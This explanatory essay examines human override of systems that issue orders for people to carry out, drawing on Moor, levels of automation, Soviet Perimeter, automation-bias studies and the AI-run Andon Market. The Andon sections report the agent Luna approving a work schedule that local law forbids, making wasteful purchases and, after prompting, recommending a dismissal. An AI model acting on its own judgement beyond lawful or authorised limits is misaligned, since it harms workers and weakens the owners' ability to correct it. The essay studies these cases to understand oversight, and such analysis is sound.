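# Human override when a computer gives the orders and people carry them out

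## Deciding, advising and commanding

A human override is an act by which a person stops, changes or reverses what an automated system has decided or ordered. In the familiar cases, such as an autopilot or a factory robot, the machine acts on the world itself, and the override is a switch or lever that takes control back. Many other systems only display a dose, a route or a work schedule on a screen, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. Whether having a person between the output and the result keeps people in control depends on what that person is able to do and what their organisation expects.

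A hypothetical hospital could use the same computer program in three ways to set a patient's dose of a blood-thinning drug. In each, the program calculates the same dose from the patient's blood results. In the first, the computer controls an infusion pump and changes the dose itself. In the second, a bedside screen shows a suggested dose, and a nurse considers it alongside what she knows of the patient before giving that dose or a different one. In the third, the nurse sees the same screen, but the hospital has instructed its nurses to give whatever dose appears, and a nurse who does otherwise must account for it afterwards.

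Suppose someone in the laboratory mistyped a result, making the dose four times too high. With the pump, somebody has to notice and stop the flow while the drug is running. With the suggestion, a nurse who thinks the figure looks odd can give less without doing anything unusual. With the order, she has to refuse. She does the same thing physically as before, leaving the syringe in the tray, but now she is breaching instructions and must be ready to defend her decision.

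A computer that makes a suggestion is an advisory system, which offers a recommendation for a person to weigh. A commanding system gives orders that the organisation expects people to follow, but it cannot carry them out itself. The subordinate is the person who receives the computer's order and would carry it out, whatever her rank. A senior surgeon who takes her operating list from a scheduling program is its subordinate in that respect. Rejecting a suggestion is an override only in a loose sense, because no decision had been made until the nurse made one.

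The software itself need not differ at all between advice and command. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, described MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It asked for laboratory results, gave its conclusions about the organisms, asked about allergies and about kidney and liver function, and then recommended a therapy. It worked from more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of preconditions with a conclusion or action, and it could display the reasoning behind a recommendation, so that a physician had some check on it. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases. For advice that is a respectable figure. Had a hospital ordered its physicians to follow MYCIN, not one rule in the program would have changed, and the recommendations that the experts did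 not accept, about one in four, would have reached patients unless a physician refused. (Not all of those were necessarily mistakes. Moor noted that experts disagree among themselves about the correct therapy in some cases.)

### The ability to decide and the power to decide

Moor was answering people who doubted that computers make decisions at all, and he first separated two senses of "deciding". In the narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, so someone who is told to pick any card, and picks one, has decided. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic might allow that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a coin toss does, but deny that they could ever decide in the broad sense.

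Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by A. L. Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting board with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the position. It adjusted the weights on those terms by playing many games, some against itself. It played badly at first but eventually beat a human champion. Moor thought this was a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. He rejected the objection that deciding must be conscious, noting that drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

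The hospital's computer can control the dose by deciding only in the narrow sense, without investigating or evaluating anything. If the hospital told its nurses to obey a random number generator, the generator would fix the dose just as firmly as a skilled program would. Investigating and evaluating affect how good the computer's doses are and whether it can give the nurse reasons for them.

Moor's other distinction, between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them, matters more here. Moor thought people confuse the two when they object that computers never decide anything because people use computers to decide. A person has the power when they are in the appropriate situation and have the authority. Many people have the ability to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution.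 Voters use the president to make decisions, in a sense, but the president is still a decision maker. Moor held that people can hand power to a computer in the same way, and that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

A computer can hold the power to decide even if it cannot physically carry out its decisions, just as a president signs an order that other people carry out. It holds this power provided that it selects a course of action, the people in charge tell others to follow its selection, and the others generally do. The hospital's instruction authorizes the dosing computer roughly as an election authorizes a president.

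Two hypothetical questions help to show who or what controls a dose. If the computer had displayed a different number, would the patient have received a different dose? And if the nurse had thought the number wrong, would the patient have received something else? If the answers are yes and no, the computer has the power, whatever the hospital's paperwork calls the system. For example, nurses may copy every suggestion from an "advisory" system straight onto the chart. Conversely, a system whose orders everybody ignores has no power. Moor warned that a computer's users may accept its output too uncritically, and he did not want "the computer says so" to count as a justification until somebody had rigorously tested the computer's competence.

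Sometimes a computer only appears to have taken over a decision. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. Managers chose both the layoff and the seniority rule, so an employee who disputes the program's list is disputing the wrong thing. Commanding systems make this mistake more likely, because the person reading the order sees the screen but not whoever set the goal.

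Moor did not think that people must always be able to override computers, but he concluded that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values. Deborah Johnson disputes that conclusion in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She suggests that people cannot keep values away from computers, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. The blood thinner is a fair example, because more of the drug means fewer clots but more bleeding, so any program that picks a dose trades one harm against the other. If she is right, a nurse could have good grounds for refusing a dose even when it has been calculated correctly.

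### Ignoring a machine that only speaks

An easy answer to worries about commanding systems is that anyone can ignore a machine that only gives instructions. The computer cannot lift the syringe, so any harm it might do depends on somebody who can see the patient and can decline to act. Unlike a valve, which opens whenever it receives the signal, a nurse might refuse an absurd order. Writers on computer ethics have relied on a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Friedman and Kahn recommended in 1992 that designers choose open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action that the user may or may not follow, over closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight. Ladd argued in 1989 that where a computer error could be disastrous, people must keep the ability to intervene and take back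 control. A system that needs people to carry out its orders seems to meet that demand automatically.

The opposite intuition is that rulers and generals also only speak, and people obey them. When a general orders an advance or a king imposes a tax, thousands of others carry it out, many of whom have weapons and could refuse. They comply because the law requires it, their pay depends on it, they fear punishment, they suppose that the person above them knows more, or they expect everyone else to comply and see no use in refusing alone. None of these reasons depends on the speaker's physical strength. On this view, lacking a body limits a computer about as much as physical weakness limits an elderly monarch.

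A computer has no authority of its own, unlike a general commanding soldiers. A nurse who gives the dose shown on a screen is really obeying the hospital, which can discipline her. But the hospital's managers have not looked at this patient and do not know what dose is on the screen. They have authorised in advance whatever number appears. Nobody in management is exercising judgement about the dose, so tracing the authority back to them does not put it under a person's control.

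The reply does establish that the lender can take the authority back. This power to revoke withdraws a system's authority altogether, whereas refusing an order leaves that authority in place. The power to refuse and the power to revoke often belong to different people. A nurse can refuse to give tonight's dose, but the decision to scrap the system next month belongs to her managers, who are asleep when the dose is due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kuflik (1999) with a related distinction between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic reviews.

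Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "can". The nurse can ignore the screen in the sense that nothing physically stops her. That has some value, and the pump offers no equivalent. But it does not show that she will refuse when she should, or that the patient will be better off if she does. Those are questions about how people behave in organisations. A commanding system also does not fit clearly into the division between open-loop and closed-loop systems. It is not closed-loop, because it does not act itself, but it is hardly open-loop either, because its user is not free to reject what it recommends.

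### The levels of automation

Engineers have a finer scale for dividing work between people and machines, and most discussions of automation use it. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on undersea vehicles and manipulators that a person controls remotely. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Fully autonomous undersea robots were not yet feasible, but intermediate levels of automation offered some of their benefits.

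The original table ran to three pages. Most people know the condensed list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The first two columns below are based on a version of that list reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The last column applies the list to the hospital.

| Level | What the computer does | Who gives the dose |
|---|---|---|
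| 1 | Offers no help | Nurse |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nurse |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nurse |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nurse |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Computer |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Computer |
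| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects that option | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Computer |

The suggestion is level 4. Level 5 is an approval gate, where the system acts only if a person approves, and level 6 is a veto window, where it acts unless a person stops it in time. The hospital's pump is at level 6 or higher, depending on what the nurse learns and when.

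The order has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale ranks how much authority a machine has to act, and a commanding system does not act. Level 4 comes closest. In the paraphrase on a set of slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, the computer at level 4 selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. This fits the nurse with the order, except that the nurse may not really have a choice. Placing a commanding system at level 4 therefore assumes that the override works.

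Johnson and colleagues help explain the gap. Sheridan and Verplank built their levels from a few elementary functions, including requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling, which here means reporting to a supervisor. Only the human can request options, and only the computer can tell. Johnson and colleagues infer that the human is the supervisor throughout the scheme, starting the activity and having an implied duty to monitor it. In a commanding system, by contrast, the computer starts the activity, the nurse performs it, and she may well have to tell the computer when she has finished.

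They also doubt that the levels form a ranking at all. If the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, it is not clear who holds the power, even though fetching options seems a lesser task than choosing among them. A screen that offers the nurse three doses, all of them too high, is still only at level 3. Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table also restricted it to decisions "for a single elemental decisive step", which might cover one dose but not a day's orders to a whole ward.

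Parasuraman and his co-authors made the scale more useful by applying its levels separately to four types of activity: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A commanding system, such as a computer that sets the dose and leaves the injection to a nurse, could then score near the top for deciding and at the bottom for acting. But these scores don't show whether the nurse must follow the computer's decision, so they fit a system she is free to ignore equally well. The scale's inventors can't fairly be blamed for this, because the 1978 report never offered the levels as guidance for design, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them.

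### What an override needs

A better starting point is an idea that Cass borrowed from Aristotle in 1996, when writing about expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone is morally responsible for an action if she caused it and acted knowingly and voluntarily. Cass identified two things that undermine the responsibility of users who are themselves experts: a policy that forces them to follow the system's advice whatever they think of it, and a lack of relevant information about the situation. Either can also prevent an override, and the hospital case shows what else an override requires.

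First, the nurse must be in a position where her refusal matters. If she injects the drug herself, the patient gets no dose when she refuses. If a pharmacist has already loaded the pump and she merely confirms that it is running, her refusal may change only the record.

She also needs to at least suspect that this particular order is wrong. The mistyped blood result makes that hard, because the screen shows a false result next to a dose that fits it. Something from elsewhere could alert her, such as yesterday's figure, the look of the patient, or her sense of what a normal dose is. She then needs time to act on the suspicion. Checking with the laboratory might take twenty minutes, and the patient may be at risk of a clot meanwhile.

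It is easy to confuse being free to refuse an order with being willing to refuse it. A nurse who would lose her job for refusing to give a dose is not free in any useful sense, even if she is certain that the dose is wrong. Another nurse may have nothing to fear and still give the dose, because she trusts the program more than her own judgement or does not want a fuss.

The remaining condition, that nobody can easily take the nurse's place, has no counterpart in Cass's account. Suppose the nurse knows the dose is wrong, has the time and nerve to refuse, and does so. Ten minutes later the system sends the same order to a colleague, who gives the injection. By Cass's standard, the first nurse is not responsible for that injection because she did not cause it. But she has not overridden the order, since the patient still received four times the right dose.

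## What changes when a person must carry out the order

A computer-controlled pump will deliver a wrong dose unless someone stops it, even if the nurse has left the room. If the computer can only order the nurse to inject the drug, the patient gets no dose until she does. This is the best argument for preferring a system that can only give orders, but its strength depends on what the nurse does while she is in the room.

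### Gates and switches

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the examples of a worker whom a learning program repeatedly prompts to label the items it is least certain about, and a manager who could in theory override a computer's hiring recommendation. They propose asking whether the process could produce any output without the person, instead of where she stands in relation to the loop.

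By their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output unless she contributes. She is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but she can intervene to prevent, change or override it. They call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

The ten-level scale of automation treats the move from an approval gate (level 5) to a veto window (level 6) as one more step in machine authority. Baum and Laux think it is a change of kind, because the person is no longer necessary. Anything that keeps a person from answering, such as sleep, a second emergency or a dead phone line, blocks the action at an approval gate but lets it go ahead in a veto window. Extending the window from ten seconds to ten hours makes a veto much more likely, but the action still goes ahead if nobody answers.

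A perfectly attentive person with a veto would stop exactly the same orders as a perfectly attentive person at a gate, so one might argue that the two arrangements differ only in degree. Baum and Laux partly agree, since someone who steps in and changes an outcome becomes causally necessary for that outcome, just as a gatekeeper is. But the arrangements still differ when nobody stops an order. The gatekeeper helped bring about the outcome and the watcher did not, although her watching still had a point if she would have stopped a bad order.

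Whether it is safer for an order to go ahead or to lapse when nobody responds depends on the task. Letting an order lapse can also do harm, because a patient who gets no blood thinner, for example, may develop a clot.

### A gate on the act but not on the choice

Whether a person is a gate depends on the process. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for her to intervene. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She has no useful role during emergency braking, though she may have one beforehand if she can adjust how readily the brakes engage.

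A computer's order to a nurse also involves two processes, one that puts a dose on the screen and one that gets the drug into the patient. The nurse can stop the second, because the drug is injected only if she acts. She may have had no part in choosing the dose, because the computer displays the same number whether she is on the ward or at home. When the same program only made suggestions, her judgement helped settle the dose. When it gives orders, she no longer helps decide the dose but is still the one who injects it.

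So the nurse can block a wrong dose, but she cannot replace it with the right one unless the hospital also lets her amend the order. She is also badly placed to supervise. Baum and Laux describe a person who must act for a process to function as an actor within it. To oversee the process, she would need preparation for the role and enough real ability to monitor and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not overseeing it. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that the roles conflict. The nurse, for example, has to get the doses out on time, and checking them slows her down.

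The causal definitions do not capture the difference between a nurse's presence and her judgement. The drug cannot be given if she is absent, but if she is present and thinking about something else, she will still give it. On a ward where following the screen is routine, she can comply without thinking but has to decide to refuse. Her physical presence is therefore a gate in the full sense, while her judgement works more like a veto, because the dose goes ahead unless she notices something and objects.

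### A thousand orders

The table uses invented numbers to compare three arrangements. In each, a computer issues 1,000 orders, 20 of them wrong. The computer may act alone, act unless a person vetoes the order, or depend on a person to carry the order out. The third arrangement appears twice, once with a person who examines the orders and once with a person who mostly doesn't.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Wrong orders stopped | Wrong orders carried out |
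|---|---|---|---|
| System acts alone | Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Veto window | Attends half the time, and then stops 60% of errors | 6 | 14 |
| Gate, orders examined | Stops 60% of errors | 12 | 8 |
| Gate, orders rubber-stamped | Stops 5% of errors | 1 | 19 |

The person with the veto is paying attention for 10 of the 20 wrong orders and stops 6 of those. The careful gatekeeper spots errors at the same rate but stops 12, because no order can be carried out while she is away, so she sees all 20.

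The rubber-stamping gatekeeper also receives all 20 faulty orders but stops only one, so she does worse than someone who is absent half the time. The veto in this example catches 30% of all errors, so a gate beats it only if the gatekeeper catches more than 30%. A gate helps only to the extent that the gatekeeper examines the orders, and an organisation chart shows that the gate exists but not what percentage of errors she catches.

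The percentage is also likely to change when an organisation switches from one arrangement to the other. If the gatekeeper is also away half the time, about 500 orders pile up waiting for her, and some 490 of them are correct. Her managers will probably want the queue to move faster, and the quickest way to do that is to check each order less closely. People also stop examining orders when errors are rare or hard to see. The table leaves out correct orders that a person refuses by mistake, which matter because a gatekeeper who stopped 60% of the errors by refusing 60% of all orders would be useless.

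### Perimeter

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. In the more detailed accounts, people were part of the launch process, although popular accounts describe a doomsday machine that would act by itself.

According to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Perimeter went on duty in 1985. It could automatically detect signs of a nuclear strike from seismic, light and over-pressure readings. If the leadership was gone, it would fire command missiles that broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles. The silos would then open even if their crews were dead, so no one there could refuse the order. Any human check that remained was with the duty officers in a bunker.

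The evidence for the officers is fairly good. An article in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes Yarynich, a Soviet officer who served in the country's first intercontinental missile division and later worked on missile command systems. In the early 1980s he visited Perimeter's bunkers, deeply buried concrete spheres where a handful of duty officers might have to decide whether to launch. The article quotes his views on the system and was written by someone who knew him.

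Accounts differ on how many people are involved. Beudot describes three officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man with a launch button and calls the system "alleged". The Center was summarising a Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* also draws on that article, so the two do not corroborate each other. According to Thompson, a dead line to the General Staff would count as a sign that the worst had happened. The system would then pass launch authority to whoever was on duty, and that person would decide whether to press the button. It might be a minister whom the government had sent in during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer.

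If Thompson is right, Perimeter was not a commanding system, because it would have settled who decided and when but left the decision to a person. But this depends largely on the officers' standing orders. If they were told to launch whenever the system reported that its conditions were met, the sensors would in effect have been giving the order, and an officer who held back would have been disobeying. The content of the standing orders matters much more than the number of officers, and none of these accounts establishes what it was.

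Even an officer who was free to choose would have had little information to go on. He would have been underground and out of contact with his superiors, and most of what he knew about the outside world would probably have come from the same instruments whose readings had just left the decision to him. Nobody knows whether he belongs in the table's 60% row or its 5% row.

### Luna and Andon Market

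A small shop in San Francisco offers a better record of what happens when people work for a computer. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, opened Andon Market on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. The company gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and told it to set up a profitable shop, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna then advertised for staff, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with the camera off, and hired several. It needed them to assemble furniture, put out stock and wash the floor, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026).

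Luna is only partly a commanding system. It tells the staff when to work and what to do, and nothing happens on the shop floor until one of them does it. But it can spend money and send emails without going through an employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* lists some of the results. Luna bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan. The day after the opening, it lost track of the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask for somebody to come in.

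Staff can correct an agent of this kind, but often only after it has bought something. The clearest example comes from a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs has put a second agent, Mona, in charge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The override worked in that nobody cooked the eggs, but the café still had all 120. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the odder purchases.

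Other corrections in San Francisco came from the company. Vedomosti reports that its employees had to point out to Luna that it had printed the shop's logo barely bigger than a pea and could not draw it the same way twice. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, describes a more serious case. A worker saving for a car asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, although by Huxiu's account local law forbids seven working days in a row. People at the company stepped in and had the approval withdrawn.

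### The dismissal in August

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company's blog post was more careful than the many headlines about a machine sacking a human being. It called the dismissal the first of its kind that the company knew of, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes it as adding that this was a case "where we had to remind her to act."

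The reminders went on for some time. Luna had written an employee handbook with an attendance policy, but the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search for its policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, it recommended parting ways only after the company asked it to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the job. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that staff also told Luna that the worker had already had warnings. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna thought the news called for a conversation, so a person had to deliver it. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

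Press accounts disagree about those earlier warnings. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* say Luna issued escalating warnings for months. Huxiu says Luna's staff were late 27 times in all and Luna never sent a formal warning. If Huxiu is right, Luna leaned towards dismissal partly because of a claim that came from the people asking the question, not from anything Luna had done.

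The power to dismiss lay with the company, and Luna gave advice at the company's request. Luna first gave a different answer, and the company responded by asking again. If the people had disagreed with the dismissal, the outcome would almost certainly have been different. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and had not done so here because the firing was warranted, News Anyway reports.

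Andon Labs replied, in a post that Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* reproduces, that most models would have done the same, and it had replayed the scenario on seven of them. That is some evidence that the recommendation was not a quirk of one model, but weaker evidence that an AI manager would dismiss anyone unprompted, because a replay that includes the company's prompts also repeats the nudge. Luna's later conduct is evidence against unprompted dismissal. In July, an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged the episode as "no issue".

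The legal position was always fairly clear. Andon Labs employs all the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so Luna had no employment contract to end. In a post launching the shop, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added the qualification "For now."

But the review was not independent. The reviewers worked for the company that had asked for the recommendation twice, which studies AI managers and had an interest in seeing one make a hard decision. Barmann (2026) goes further in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, seeing no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. Baum and Laux anticipate the general problem. Where the people in the loop are also the only plausible overseers, they suggest adding someone at another level of the organisation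 who had no hand in the decision. Such a person would quite possibly have agreed here, because the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so a closer case would be a better test of the arrangement.

### Control from below and from above

The people who corrected Luna and Mona held two kinds of control. Staff can control the system from below by refusing to carry out an order, and owners can control it from above by cancelling a single decision, rewriting its instructions, or revoking its authority. In Baum and Laux's terms, the staff are gates on particular acts, while the owners hold a switch on the system. The owners can use that switch as events unfold, after a periodic review, or in advance by limiting what the system may do.

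Andon Labs both monitors Luna and relies on it to report problems. News Anyway reports that software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, and that staff can then intervene by message. Other matters reach the company only if Luna raises them. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's own site, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking problems such as broken tools or strategic uncertainties to "the Board". An agent will not report a problem it does not recognise, and the request to work all of May looked to Luna like a simple kindness.

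That request also shows a limit of relying on subordinates to stop bad orders. The person who would have carried out the unlawful schedule had asked for it, and a subordinate who likes an order is no check on it, even if she is free to refuse. With the eggs, the baristas were well placed to spot the problem because they were in the kitchen and could see that it had no stove, whereas somebody reading logs at head office might have approved the purchase.

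Refusal doesn't help either when the computer fails to give an order it should have given. Much of what went wrong at Andon Market was of this kind, including the missing rota and the months of lateness. Workers who benefit from such omissions have little reason to complain. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity."

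Control from above depends on access to the system, not seniority. The Conversation recounts the case of a worker named Diallo, who lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system, after which various automated systems took over. His managers could neither explain what had happened nor overrule the system. Perimeter is the extreme case, since on Thompson's account the bunker receives its authority only once the people above it have stopped answering, which leaves only control from below.

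Andon Labs itself has little faith in gates. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its backer Y Combinator, states that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The rubber-stamping row of the table supports that, and the published accounts don't show the company's reviewers rejecting a dismissal. But a person did stop the month without a day off, and the baristas stopped the eggs. The claim is reasonable for gates where nobody checks the orders, but too strong for gates where someone does.

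Switching a system off also causes problems if the staff cannot work without it. In June, two visitors from the Beth Israel Deaconess medical centre tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could have refused an order from Luna at any time but, The Next Web reports, could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised the staff to take money.

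## Noticing that an order is wrong

A nurse can stop a bad order only if something makes her doubt it. If a blood result was mistyped, the dose calculated from it will still match the record, so she needs information about the patient from another source. She could call someone who can read the result off the laboratory's own machine. A check is useful only if it can give the right answer when the computer is wrong, so a second screen that draws on the same record would not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The nurse is therefore likely to comply more readily when an order is hard to check.

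She also needs to know what the order is for. An order to withhold tonight's dose is sensible if the patient is having an operation in the morning. A nurse who hasn't heard about the operation may refuse the order, though it is correct, and one who doesn't know that the order depended on the operation may follow it even after the surgeon has cancelled. The baristas in Stockholm could object to 120 eggs because they knew that a café buys eggs to cook them. A warehouse worker instructed through a headset to move a pallet from one bay to another may not know why, and then almost any pallet could be the right one as far as he can tell.

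A person carrying out a system's orders can check them better if she knows how the system tends to fail. If she knows that the program accepts whatever figure the laboratory types, she will look twice at a result that has jumped since yesterday. Knowing only that the program is right 98% of the time wouldn't help her decide which orders to suspect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver who knew of that weakness would have had a reason to watch the road more closely in strong light. People who don't know a system's weaknesses may overestimate it. The EDPS warns that operators may also feel too poorly qualified to challenge a system that works on complex or specialised data.

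A recommendation with reasons can supply some of the knowledge needed to notice a mistake. MYCIN could display the rules behind a therapy, so a physician might have noticed that it was relying on a laboratory result he knew was out of date. An order such as "Give 20 milligrams" leaves out the facts about the patient, the purpose of the dose and the program's confidence level. A hospital could print reasons under its orders too, but it has less incentive to do so if it doesn't expect staff to weigh them.

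*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies found medical professionals especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information with which to question them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. A bare command has two features that tend to increase this bias, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). It gives a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and it doesn't indicate how confident the system is in that particular case.

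### Hits and false refusals

Even a well-informed nurse will sometimes be unsure whether an order is wrong, and she then has to decide how much doubt is enough to refuse. Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which deals with picking out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong order. A hit means refusing a wrong order, and a false refusal means refusing a correct one. The hit rate is the share of wrong orders that she refuses.

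Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders are wrong and the nurse, like the careful gatekeeper described earlier, stops 60% of them. If she also refuses 5% of the right orders, she correctly refuses 12 orders and wrongly refuses 49, so about four in five of her 61 refusals are mistakes.

She is nevertheless fairly good at the task, since she is twelve times as likely to refuse a wrong order as a right one. Most of her refusals are mistakes because right orders far outnumber wrong ones. If *p* is the share of orders that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the rate of false refusals, the share of her refusals that are justified is *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

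If the same nurse worked with a poor program that got 200 of 1,000 orders wrong, she would refuse 160 orders and be right about 120 of them. With an excellent program that got only two wrong, she would be right in about one of every 43 refusals. People who question a program therefore appear to get worse at it as the program improves, even if their skill stays the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single accuracy score cannot describe a checker. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well she can tell wrong orders from right ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of a problem she requires before she refuses. The usual formulas are *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The nurse in the example has a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of about 0.7.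 The positive *c* means that she leans towards carrying orders out.

The table keeps her sensitivity at 1.9 and changes only her criterion.

| When she refuses | Wrong orders refused (of 20) | Right orders refused (of 980) | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 7 | 10 | About 2 in 5 |
| As in the example | 12 | 49 | About 1 in 5 |
| On slight doubt | 18 | 263 | About 1 in 16 |

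Telling her to be more vigilant may just move her down the table, where she catches more errors but also refuses many more correct orders. Telling her to trust the system moves her back up. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. To catch more errors without refusing more correct orders, she needs a higher *d′*, which requires better information or more skill.

Even with a *d′* of 3, she could refuse 18 of the 20 wrong orders only by also refusing 5% of the right ones. Of her 67 refusals, 49 would then be mistakes. A manager who judged her by the share of her refusals that were justified would probably conclude that she should refuse less often.

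### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automation into errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A pilot who does not notice that an aircraft on autopilot has drifted from its planned altitude makes an error of omission. Jovchevski and colleagues count either kind as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. By their definition, a nurse who had only a mistyped result to go on did not show automation bias, because she lacked the information to recognize the mistake.

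In a classic 1992 experiment, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire, in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The technology is long out of date, but the experiment is closer to testing obedience to a command than most later ones are, because airlines train pilots to follow checklists.

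The shutdown rates do not show whether the pilots overlooked the instruments or saw them and believed the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong. Their example of strong bias is from the Iraq War in 2003, when crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Investigators found that the crews had accepted the system's classification of the threat even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. If a nurse has looked at the screen and still trusts the computer, a reminder to look will not help, and neither will extra information on the screen if the nurse doesn't look at it.

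For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

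These effects are enormous, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the figures cannot be generalised directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the gap is the help that good suggestions gave. Measuring the harm would require knowing how the same radiologists would have rated the same images alone.

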